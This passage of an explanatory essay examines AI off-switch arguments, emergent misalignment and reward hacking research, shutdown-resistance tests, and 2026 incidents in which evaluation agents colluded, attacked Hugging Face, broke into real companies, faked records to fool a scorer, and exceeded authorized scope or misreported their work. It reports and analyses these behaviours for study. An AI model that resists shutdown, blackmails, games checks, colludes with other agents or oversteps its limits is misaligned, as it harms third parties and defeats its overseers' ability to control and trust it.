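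LeCun's remedy is to add a term to the objective. If that term is a penalty of 0.05 for disabling the switch, disabling it yields only 0.949, so the robot leaves it alone. But if the person becomes worried and the chance that she uses the switch rises to 20 percent, leaving it alone yields only 0.80. The robot then disables the switch despite the penalty, just when she is most likely to need it.

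The designers could make the penalty as large as the value of the coffee, and then this robot would never gain by disabling the switch. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in an essay for Human Progress, suggests a rule that does this automatically, by setting the reward to zero whenever the machine resists being shut down. But resistance is hard to recognize. The robot could leave the switch alone but lock the kitchen door, or wait until the person goes to lunch. If a monitoring program catches such a trick with probability $q$, and the person would otherwise switch the robot off with probability $p$, the trick yields about $1-q$ and cooperation yields $1-p$, so the robot gains from the trick whenever $q$ is smaller than $p$.

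Boudry also points out that no chess program resists being switched off when it is about to deliver checkmate. But a chess program has no model of its power supply, no move that affects it, and an objective that covers only the board. Russell's argument applies to a system that can predict what will happen in the world, chooses actions for their later results, and can affect its own off switch. An AI agent with a command line might meet all these conditions.

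Boudry would make a machine's goals conditional and limited in time, so that it pursues them only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. These goals would need careful wording, because a robot that earns a point per cup only while it is running loses all its future points when somebody switches it off, which gives it a reason to stay on. Its designers would have to remove that reason without giving it a reason to switch itself off.

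Some researchers doubt that intelligent systems would try to protect themselves and gather resources. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals would realize it had to survive. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that a person who goes to get you a coffee doesn't first accumulate resources and make sure nobody can stop her. But a person cares about many things besides coffee and will settle for a decent chance of getting it, whereas Russell's result depends on a machine that maximizes one quantity. Mitchell is right that intelligence doesn't require this kind of maximizing.

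### LeCun's five replies

When LeCun posted the 2019 article on Facebook, Russell, Zador, Bengio and others argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. LeCun answered the coffee example with five points:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself.
2. Nobody would be stupid enough to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
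3. Competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective when it caused unforeseen behavior.
4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and people could attack it. A virus is far less intelligent than you but can still kill you.
5. A second machine, built only to neutralize the first, would win if it had similar computing power.

The point about finished tasks is correct, but it doesn't help until the coffee has been delivered. Many valuable jobs also have no natural end, such as making money on the stock market, an example one commenter had already given for an AI.

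Russell answered the point about stupidity with his social media example. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and had also stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this proved his case, because Facebook had changed the objective only after putting the wrong one into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw nothing unusual in this, saying that people always correct incentives when bad side effects appear. Facebook's history fits both accounts. Capable engineers chose a bad objective, and they could replace it because their software could not stop them.

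LeCun thought updating the objective of a much more capable machine would be easier than correcting a child or a corporation, because engineers can change the objective directly. Bengio worried that more powerful agents can more easily exploit a badly chosen objective and do more damage when they do, which leaves less time to react. By the end of the exchange, LeCun thought they might agree that nobody can predict every effect of a fixed objective, and that people must be able to change it. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful machine with a bad objective that nobody could change.

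Zador supported the point about physical limits by arguing that a robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, so killing them would rarely be its best plan. A robot too powerful to fear retaliation, he added, could simply put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things people are trying to avoid. A vulnerable machine has a reason to keep people cooperative, but it could do that either by behaving well or by hiding what it was doing.

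LeCun had once proposed a specialized defender half in jest, but this time he gave no sign of joking. Zador had also suggested "protector robots", at least as well armed as the coffee robots. Russell called this solution terrifying, and Bengio took him to mean that the defenders could also have bad objectives and would already have weapons. LeCun said he meant something more like a police force with authority only over AI.

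He also suggested using equally powerful AI to set objectives, much as some image generators learn from a second network that judges their output. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a judge that never changes ends up repeating the same output. Bengio thought people might well solve the problem, but he said that LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving it while Russell was not. He also said it was not too early to start thinking about these issues. LeCun said they were "arguing about the sex of angels" because they did not have even the beginning of a design.

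LeCun's best point, which is not among the five, came late in the exchange. He said that developers train a system in advance to optimize an objective, and that the finished system then does its task without regard to that objective. If so, a robot rewarded for getting coffee during training may not be calculating how to get as much coffee as possible. Russell's mathematics is sound for a machine that does calculate this, but it doesn't show that training produces such a machine.

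Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who blogs as turntrout, later complained that both sides should have debated how likely seeking power is to be the best strategy for the objectives a machine might have, or how likely a machine is to learn to seek power in training. He is right that "must" is too strong for either side. Russell proved that resistance is optimal in one small example, and LeCun showed that designers could prevent it in some others.

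### A machine that isn't sure what people want

Russell helped develop an alternative to penalties in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which analyzes a robot that tries to do what a person wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

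In a simplified case, suppose the robot estimates a 60 percent chance that an action is worth +1 to the person who can switch the robot off, and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −1. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for her decision and she never makes mistakes, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6. The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, even though nobody has added a penalty for disabling it.

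The robot benefits from waiting because the person knows something that it doesn't. If lightning were as likely to stop a good action as a bad one, the robot would gain nothing by exposing itself to lightning.

If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, she allows a good action with probability $1-e$ and a bad one with probability $e$, so waiting is worth $0.6(1-e)-0.4e=0.6-e$. When $e$ is greater than 0.4, the robot does better by acting immediately. More generally, if the robot assigns probability $p$ to the action being good, where $p$ is more than one half, acting is worth $2p-1$ and waiting is worth $p-e$. The robot therefore bypasses the person when $e$ is greater than $1-p$, that is, when she is more likely to be wrong than it is. For example, a robot that is 99 percent sure the action is good will bypass anyone who makes mistakes more than 1 percent of the time.

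Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve and the person makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. They found that the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the robot's belief, $\dot{\pi}$ measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value to her increases, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is more attractive when the robot is uncertain and the person can tell good actions from bad ones, and less attractive when the robot's best guess strongly favors one choice and she often overrules it. The robot should sometimes ignore the person. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler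 to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

However, a robot that knows little about what people want often can't identify a useful action to propose, and the problem gets worse as the number of possible actions grows. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between a robot that is too certain to accept correction and one that is too uncertain to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) modeled a robot that learns about people's preferences from what they communicate. If the human reasons imperfectly, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

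These results are less comforting for a superintelligence. As a machine gets better at predicting what people want, its chance of error falls, while theirs stays about the same. Little is lost when it goes ahead if its confidence is justified, but if it is overconfident, it will overrule people who are right, and they may not be able to tell which case they are in. In the game, the person's decision is also the robot's only source of new information. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and decide for itself. The game also assumes that the robot already aims to serve the person, which nobody knows how to guarantee in a trained network.

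### Feelings, choices and drives

People who ask whether machines will have emotions may be asking about the ability to feel, the role emotions play in making choices, or built-in drives such as hunger. A machine could have any one of these without the others.

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio made the best-known case that people need emotion to choose well. In his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*, he described patients with damage to the front of the brain who still did well on intelligence tests but felt little emotion and made ruinous decisions. One spent nearly half an hour weighing two dates for his next appointment, then agreed at once when Damasio picked one for him. Damasio concluded that emotion marks some options as good or bad before people start to reason about them. His evidence comes from human brains. It suggests that a machine would also need some way to rank its options, but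 a chess program does this with a number, and nobody thinks it has emotions.

LeCun would deliberately build in a way for the machine to rank situations. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes how a machine with a world model would choose between actions. A cost module gives each predicted situation a number, and the machine searches for the actions that lead to the lowest total. In slides from the same year, LeCun (2022) called this number "discomfort". The cost module has two parts. Engineers write the *intrinsic cost*, which training cannot change, and the *critic* learns from experience to predict future intrinsic cost.

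For example, engineers might give a warehouse robot a high intrinsic cost for hitting a person and a lower one for running out of power. If the world model predicts that the short route will take the robot too close to a worker, the robot takes a longer one. After a few days, the critic will have learned that the robot usually runs out of power if its battery is half empty at the far end of the building, and the robot will start back earlier.

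LeCun claimed in the paper that machines of this kind would inevitably have an equivalent of emotions. According to The Decoder, he has since defined emotions as "anticipation of outcomes". By that definition, the critic's early warning about the battery would count as something like worry. The definition concerns what emotions do, so it leaves open whether the robot feels anything.

The intrinsic cost is a built-in drive. The cost for running out of power is even a mild survival drive, but an engineer put it there on purpose, so LeCun can still say that machines have only the drives people give them. The harder part is writing a program that computes the right cost from cameras and sensors. A cost based on battery level is easy to compute, but nobody knows how to compute one based on whether the robot has deceived someone.

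LeCun's design also resembles Russell's coffee robot more than a chatbot does, because it picks the actions that best serve a fixed objective. In 2019 LeCun could tell Russell that no such machine existed outside games and simple simulations. If he now builds one, its safety will depend largely on whether the intrinsic cost covers everything that matters, including tampering with its off switch.

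Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, thinks real caring requires more than a cost module. He told Quanta Magazine that a machine could care about its survival only if it had a body that constantly had to maintain itself and might fail to. Survival would then be its most basic concern, so it might refuse a job because it was overheating. On this view, Hinton is wrong, because a machine can't acquire real concern for its survival as a subgoal. Di Paolo may be right about caring, but Russell's robot disables its off switch so that it can fetch coffee, and it doesn't have to care about its survival, or even about coffee, to do that.

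### Emotion concepts inside a language model

LLMs have no intrinsic cost and no body, but they were trained on a great deal of writing about people, who do have feelings. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's models, for traces of what it had learned about feelings.

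The researchers listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters experiencing each emotion. A model processes text by turning it into long lists of numbers called *activations*. To find the pattern of numbers that represents desperation, for example, the researchers averaged the activations for all the stories about desperate characters and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They could then measure how strongly this pattern appeared in other text, or add some of it to the model's activations, which is called *steering*.

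The patterns appeared to follow meaning as well as individual words. When the researchers raised only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, the emotion patterns changed as the dose became dangerous. Steering also changed the model's stated preferences. Adding the "blissful" pattern to the text describing an activity made the model more likely to choose that activity, and adding the "hostile" pattern made it less likely.

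The researchers also used a test in which the model, acting as a company's email assistant, learns that the company will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final one recognized the test too often to blackmail anyone. Without steering, the early version blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of attempts. Adding a small amount of desperation raised this to 72 percent, and adding the same amount of calm lowered it to zero. In programming tasks that had no honest solution, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 percent when the model was steered toward the least desperation to about 70 percent when it was steered toward the most.

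Adding either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail, so the model did not simply behave worse in a bad mood. With a lot of added anger, it told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

Steering shows that these patterns can change what a model does, but because it is an artificial intervention, it can't show how often desperation affects behavior in ordinary use. The researchers have some evidence on this from six versions of the scenario, where those that led to more blackmail also activated desperation more strongly before the model wrote anything. They stress that none of this implies the model feels anything, and they found no lasting emotional state in its activity. The Luo Lab at Stanford thinks it is debatable whether the results reveal anything about biological brains, but suggests that a kind of psychiatric monitoring could be useful for LLMs.

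The study reveals a gap in Zador and LeCun's argument. A language model did not evolve, but it learned from text written by people, who did evolve and who often write about fear, revenge and not wanting to die. A model can therefore learn to act like a frightened person even though it never needed fear to survive. In his essay for Human Progress, Boudry considers such behavior role-play, but still thinks it is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to a user's email and bank account.

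### Dogs, cats and companies

Even if machines didn't evolve in the past, they might be evolving now. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) summarizes his dispute over this with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. Natural selection requires variation, inheritance, and differences in survival or reproduction that depend on the inherited traits. Hendrycks argues that AI already meets these conditions because models differ, each generation builds on the last, and the ones that do best survive in the market. He expects competition to push companies and armies toward agents that are deceptive, power-seeking and weakly constrained by morality.

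Boudry and his coauthor, the philosopher Simon Friederich, agree that the conditions hold but say that dogs meet them too. Breeders decided which dogs would reproduce and got rid of the ones that attacked people, so most dogs are friendly. Boudry and Friederich think that selection tends to produce selfishness only when it is blind. People still decide which AI models to develop and release, so AI is domesticated in their sense. If a chatbot tells someone to leave his wife, the company rushes to fix it. Boudry adds that fierce competition doesn't have to make products dangerous. He gives the example of airlines, which compete hard but have become much safer because passengers want safe flights.

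The comparison with dogs is good but not entirely reassuring. Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that human breeders can act only on "external and visible characters". AI companies can look inside a model to some extent, but they still select mainly on observable behavior, and a fault that stays hidden during testing can survive many rounds of selection. Boudry admits that thousands of years of breeding have not removed the survival instinct from cattle or sheep. His airline example also assumes that the customer is the person at risk. Someone who buys an AI agent to negotiate for her might not mind if it deceives the other side.

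The two sides are closer on the most dangerous case, in which AI systems compete without human control. Boudry accepts that such systems could become ruthless and resist being switched off. In his later essay, he says the most likely route to this is for AI to go "feral", copying itself and changing outside its makers' control, and that governments should probably ban AI that can replicate itself. Friederich now worries less about evolution producing selfish AI but still worries about other ways AI could cause disaster.

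### What the person at the switch needs to know

Whether a machine feels anything matters for how people ought to treat it, but very little for control. A robot can disable its off switch without having feelings, and one that has them might still accept being switched off. Feelings could matter indirectly, by affecting the judgment of the person deciding whether to switch the machine off. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL says it is afraid while an astronaut disconnects it. A machine that pleads convincingly could make people hesitate whether or not it is telling the truth, which would raise the human's error rate in the off-switch game.

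Whether "goal" is literally the right word matters little compared with how far ahead a system plans, whether it treats correction as information or as an obstacle, and whether people still control how it is copied and changed. Engineers can settle some of these questions by design, but for trained networks they have to find the answers by experiment.

Researchers could compare Russell's explanation of resistance with Boudry's by giving an agent the same task many times and varying the chance that somebody will switch it off, the value of finishing, and the penalty for interfering. If the agent is calculating as the coffee robot does, it should interfere more when a shutdown is likelier or the task is worth more, and less when the penalty rises. If it is playing a part, its behavior should depend more on how much the scenario resembles a thriller. A company would want to prevent both kinds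 of resistance. Penalties might work on an agent that calculates, if the company could make them large enough and catch the agent interfering, but an agent that is acting out a story might ignore them and need different training.

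## How goals form in trained systems, and what recent failures show

LeCun's claim that machines have only the drives people give them assumes that people choose those drives. That is true when an engineer writes an intrinsic cost by hand, but not when developers train a network, which can end up pursuing something they never wanted even if they rewarded exactly the right thing.

### The coin at the end of the level

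Suppose a network controls a character in a video game. At each moment it gives every possible move a probability, and the program picks a move accordingly. When the game ends, the program counts the reward $R$. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, it then adjusts the network's numbers, $\theta$, for every move $a$ that the character made in a situation $s$:

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

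Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability the network gave that move, $\nabla_\theta$ finds the change in the numbers that would raise it fastest, and $\eta$ keeps the step small. Moves that came before a large reward become more likely in similar situations. The reward enters only as a multiplier, so the formula doesn't include what the reward was for. If two aims lead to the same moves throughout training, the rewards and adjustments are the same for both.

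Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed a possible consequence of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through randomly generated levels. Only the coin earned a reward, and during training it was always at the far right end. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The character still jumped the pits and avoided the enemies, but it usually ran to the right end, often past the coin.

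This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its developers meant to teach. The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "run to the right" fit the training data equally well.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in only 2 percent of training levels made the character miss it much less often. Suppose the coin is moved in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the levels, and a character that just runs right picks it up by accident in a fraction $h$ of those. Running right then earns $\varepsilon(1-h)$ less per level than going for the coin. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, both earn the same, and training does not favor going for the coin. If $\varepsilon$ is 2 percent and $h$ is one half, the difference is 1 percent of the reward, which is small but adds up over many levels.

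The repair took little effort because the researchers knew which feature of the game to vary. Developers of a general-purpose model would have to guess which of thousands of accidental regularities it has picked up. They also can't train it in the situation that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, where the machine really could overpower them.

Two related experiments more closely resemble this summer's events. In another of Langosco's games, an agent earned rewards by opening chests with keys, and keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent collected far more than it could use, so it was pursuing keys even when they no longer helped it earn rewards. Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2022) trained an agent to visit colored spheres in the right order, alongside an expert partner that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the partner. When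 the researchers substituted a partner that went the wrong way, the agent kept following it and lost points at each wrong sphere.

It's reasonable to doubt that these small networks have goals, since "runs right" may describe a bundle of habits. Those habits were still good enough to get the character past every obstacle to the wrong place, which is already a problem for anyone relying on it to get the coin.

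### Bad lessons that spread

Sometimes the reward itself is wrong, and a system learns to earn it in a way the designers did not intend. This is called *reward hacking*. In a famous case from about ten years ago, a system steering a boat in a racing game learned to circle round collecting the same targets and never finished the race. Language models usually do it by writing a program that passes its tests without doing what the programmer wanted. Developers had long treated this as an annoyance, but experiments since 2025 suggest that it can also change how a model behaves outside coding.

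Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect by accident and described it in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing about ethics, people or AI. The researchers then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including the view that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

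In the most informative part of the study, a control, Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security class. That copy did not become misaligned. So the code alone can't explain the misalignment, and what the code implied about the assistant must matter.

One plausible explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of writer, and further training strengthens its imitation of whichever kind is most likely to produce the training examples. Suppose the odds are initially 1,000 to 1 that the assistant is honest. Suppose also that an honest assistant would slip an unmentioned security hole into 1 percent of its answers, and a malicious one into 50 percent. Each example of such an answer multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so after two examples the odds are 5 to 2 that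 the assistant is malicious. If a student has asked for insecure code, an honest assistant is as likely to write it as a malicious one, so the odds don't change. Real training is messier than this calculation, but in 2025 researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside such models that behaved like a "toxic persona". They could also undo most of the damage by training on a few hundred good examples.

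Other groups have reproduced the effect. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. It appeared in models as small as half a billion parameters, and the rate of misaligned answers reached 40 percent. When *Nature* published the original work in January 2026, Betley and colleagues reported rates of up to 50 percent. They also said they had no complete explanation, that results varied a lot between models and questions, and that answers to odd questions may not predict what a model would do in real use.

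In those studies, researchers deliberately trained the models on bad examples. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) tested whether ordinary training could produce the same result. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be cheated on. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point, its scores got worse on every measure of misalignment, although the training rewarded only passing tests.

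The researchers asked the model to help write a program for detecting reward hacking. It tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts, and its detectors were about 65 percent as effective as those from a normal model. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned deceptively about half the time. Standard safety training then made it behave well in conversation but left much of the misalignment in place when it worked as an agent.

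The researchers found a strange remedy, which was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable because it would help them understand their tests. The model cheated as much as before, but its broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent. This fits the security class control, since a model that has permission to cheat can do so without becoming dishonest in general.

MacDiarmid and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment has limits. They gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks that allowed it, and the resulting model was bad at hiding its behavior. But together with Betley's work, the experiment undermines the idea that designers choose a machine's goals one by one. Designers choose examples and rewards, and the model can generalize from them in ways nobody specified.

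### Tests with an off switch

The most widely reported tests of whether AI models resist shutdown come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities. In 2025 its researchers gave models a series of easy arithmetic problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem, and the model had enough access to prevent this. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. A larger study later that year covered 13 models and more than 100,000 runs. Several models interfered despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown, one of them in up to 97 percent of runs, depending on the wording.

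Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They thought the instructions conflicted, because the model had to finish the problems and also allow a shutdown that would stop it from finishing. Its written reasoning was mostly about completing the task. When they stated that allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems, the models they tested stopped interfering with it.

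Palisade accepted that wording matters a great deal, but it still found some interference with shutdown after making its instructions more precise, and said that ambiguity couldn't be the whole explanation. Its researchers were also surprised to find that models obeyed less often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the developer's part of the prompt, which is supposed to carry more authority.

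In his 2025 lecture, Hinton described an older, more dramatic test in which a chatbot copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. Quanta Magazine checked the transcripts of a very similar test by Apollo Research and found that the researchers had instructed the model to advance renewable energy "at all cost" and told it that nothing else mattered. Those instructions weaken the result, although Apollo still saw scheming on rare occasions without them.

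These results are strong evidence against a survival instinct in the models of 2025, but they are less reassuring about control. Rajamanoharan and Nanda argue that the models were trying to finish the task and treated the shutdown as an obstacle. Russell's coffee robot behaves in roughly the same way, except that a clear instruction was enough to stop the models. By the following summer, it mattered in practice whether a clear instruction is always enough.

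### Twelve hundred agents

ExploitGym tests hacking ability. It gives an agent software with a known flaw, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret piece of data called a flag. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it, intending to keep them apart from one another and off the internet.

About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave one another messages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits. They spent six days inside OpenAI and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning that the models write before they act. By 11 July, about 700 agents were taking part in an attack on Hugging Face, where developers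 share models and data.

Part of the explanation is that many tasks were impossible, because the specified flaw did not give access to the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, since an agent with a solvable task could just solve it.

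The agents had worked out the flags within hours by a shortcut. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and concluded that a scorer would inspect their transcripts and fail them for not using the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face to look for data that might show how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym made no such check, so they could have submitted their flags on the first night and passed.

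The instructions said to use only the specified flaw, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These findings contradict more charitable early reports, such as Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the agents might not have considered the work cheating.

The investigators used an AI model to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Agents could have several:

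| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the target software | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

Two thirds of these agents wanted access or passwords that might be useful later, which looks like one of the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom listed. Self-preservation, the best-known of those goals, was nearly absent. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably end their runs, because the results might help the other agents. One weighed its large remaining budget against the benefit to the group and concluded that sacrifice was rational. Agents near the end of their runs passed their notes to newer ones, and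 the group was hard to stop even though many of its members didn't mind stopping.

A few agents refused to join, and others set unexpected limits. During the break-in, one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and another vetoed the idea as social engineering. None told a human what was happening, and the investigators found only three to six that considered doing so.

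In at least 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had inserted small false entries to test a way of faking their own records. The investigators found that the agents meant to deceive the imagined scorer, and only rarely and weakly reasoned about hiding from people. This finding calls for some caution because GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and copies of it had taken part in the attack. The investigators say that it tended to take the agents' side and that they can't rule out that it misled them. They also could not run experiments on the research model behind 95 percent of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public details from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

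Their remit did not include how the behavior arose in training, so the evidence on that comes from OpenAI. It found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced them. It also thinks the secret messaging began as a generalization from exercises in which agents were supposed to cooperate. If so, this was the same kind of failure as CoinRun, on a larger scale. "Work with the other agents on your task" and "work with any agents you find" had fit the training record about equally well. Some agents took orders from unfamiliar agents, much as Shah's agent had followed the wrong partner. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's servers, then read a message from another agent telling it to go ahead, and treated the message as authorization.

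### Anthropic's review

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, across three incidents, a Claude model broke into a real organization's systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests meant that they did, so they had not escaped from anything. When a search for the flag led them to real companies, they mostly assumed that the companies were part of the exercise.

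The models reacted differently once there were signs that the targets were real:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognized in all four of its runs that the system was real and carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious software package. It noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock said 2026. Fifteen real systems ran the package.
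- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the test.

Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents more an operational failure than an alignment failure. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the facts mostly support it. Mythos 5 is the hardest case for that view. To publish its package, it needed an account, which required an email address, which it thought required a phone number, and it tried several ways to get money for one. Anthropic concedes that this fell short of ideal behavior whatever the model believed. A model that has gone to so much trouble has some reason to conclude that none of it is real, and developers can't rely on its judgment about whether it is in a test if that judgment determines how it behaves.

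Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that the newest model was the one that stopped. But the evidence is a single run, with a different scenario for each model, and Anthropic admits it was not a controlled comparison.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

At the end of September, OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, this time without an accident having happened first. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond what users had authorized without checking with them, and that in some tests it misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

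OpenAI had also been trying to stop its models from giving up too early, and had succeeded. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain said it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. An agent can treat both a locked door and a rule against opening it as obstacles. OpenAI doesn't yet know what caused the problem, but it may be the same persistence that customers wanted.

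OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, the version it did release, stays within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both in simulated hacking exercises, and Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2 percent of runs, against 6.3 percent for Sol. In some runs, Astra continued even after the instructions had said that anything not listed was out of bounds, sometimes noting that the action was outside its scope and giving a reason to do it anyway.

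Both claims could be true. AISI switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra may have guessed that the simulation wasn't real. The 29.2 percent figure also reflects both willingness and skill. If Sol and Astra each attempted 30 attacks in 100 runs, and Sol succeeded in a fifth of its attempts while Astra succeeded in nearly all, their scores would look much like these even though they were equally willing. Counting attempts and successes separately would help show whether the models differ in willingness, skill or both.

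### Leaky sandboxes or overreach

LeCun told Fortune on 1 October that the summer's incidents were "totally preventable". In the interview, which Constantin summarizes, he said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". (A sandbox is a sealed-off computer environment for running untrusted programs.) Jordan agrees about the engineering, and told Cerf that OpenAI had been running "rather stupid experiments", letting the agents do whatever they wanted and encouraging them.

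OpenAI's own account gives plenty of evidence for this. One of its teams noticed the messaging and the internet access in late May, six weeks before the attack, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI had software that reads models' reasoning and raises an alarm, but was not running it on these tests. The company believes the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In a later experiment, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and surrounding software its customers get.

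On the other reading, which OpenAI accepts along with the security failures, the agents knowingly exceeded their scope to complete a task. A better sandbox would have contained them without changing what they were trying to do.

Whether LeCun is right depends on what he means by "asked". If he means the written instructions, he is wrong about Hugging Face, because the instructions allowed one method and the agents spent days on others. He is closer to being right about Anthropic's models, which had an open-ended order to find the flag. If he means that training had rewarded this kind of behavior, he may well be right about OpenAI's agents too, and so may Jordan when he says that OpenAI encouraged it. But nobody at OpenAI set out to reward breaking into other companies, so the engineers would have asked for something without knowing it. That would cast doubt on the premise that designers choose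 a machine's goals.

A leaky sandbox and an overreaching agent can easily occur together, so we can't tell from the incidents alone how much each contributed, but an experiment might help. Researchers could put the same model in a sealed imitation of the internet, include some impossible tasks, and vary how clearly the instructions set the limits and whether the model loses reward for reporting that a task is impossible. If LeCun is right, attempts to leave the permitted area should almost vanish once the instructions are clear, as they did for Rajamanoharan and Nanda. If the agents are overreaching, attempts should continue despite clear limits and become more common when the task is impossible or the agent has more time. AISI's tests are the closest to this experiment so far, and they support the overreach explanation to some extent, because Astra sometimes continued after an explicit limit.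 OpenAI's hundredfold reduction supports LeCun's view, though it isn't clear how much of it came from better instructions and how much from software that restricts what the agent can do.

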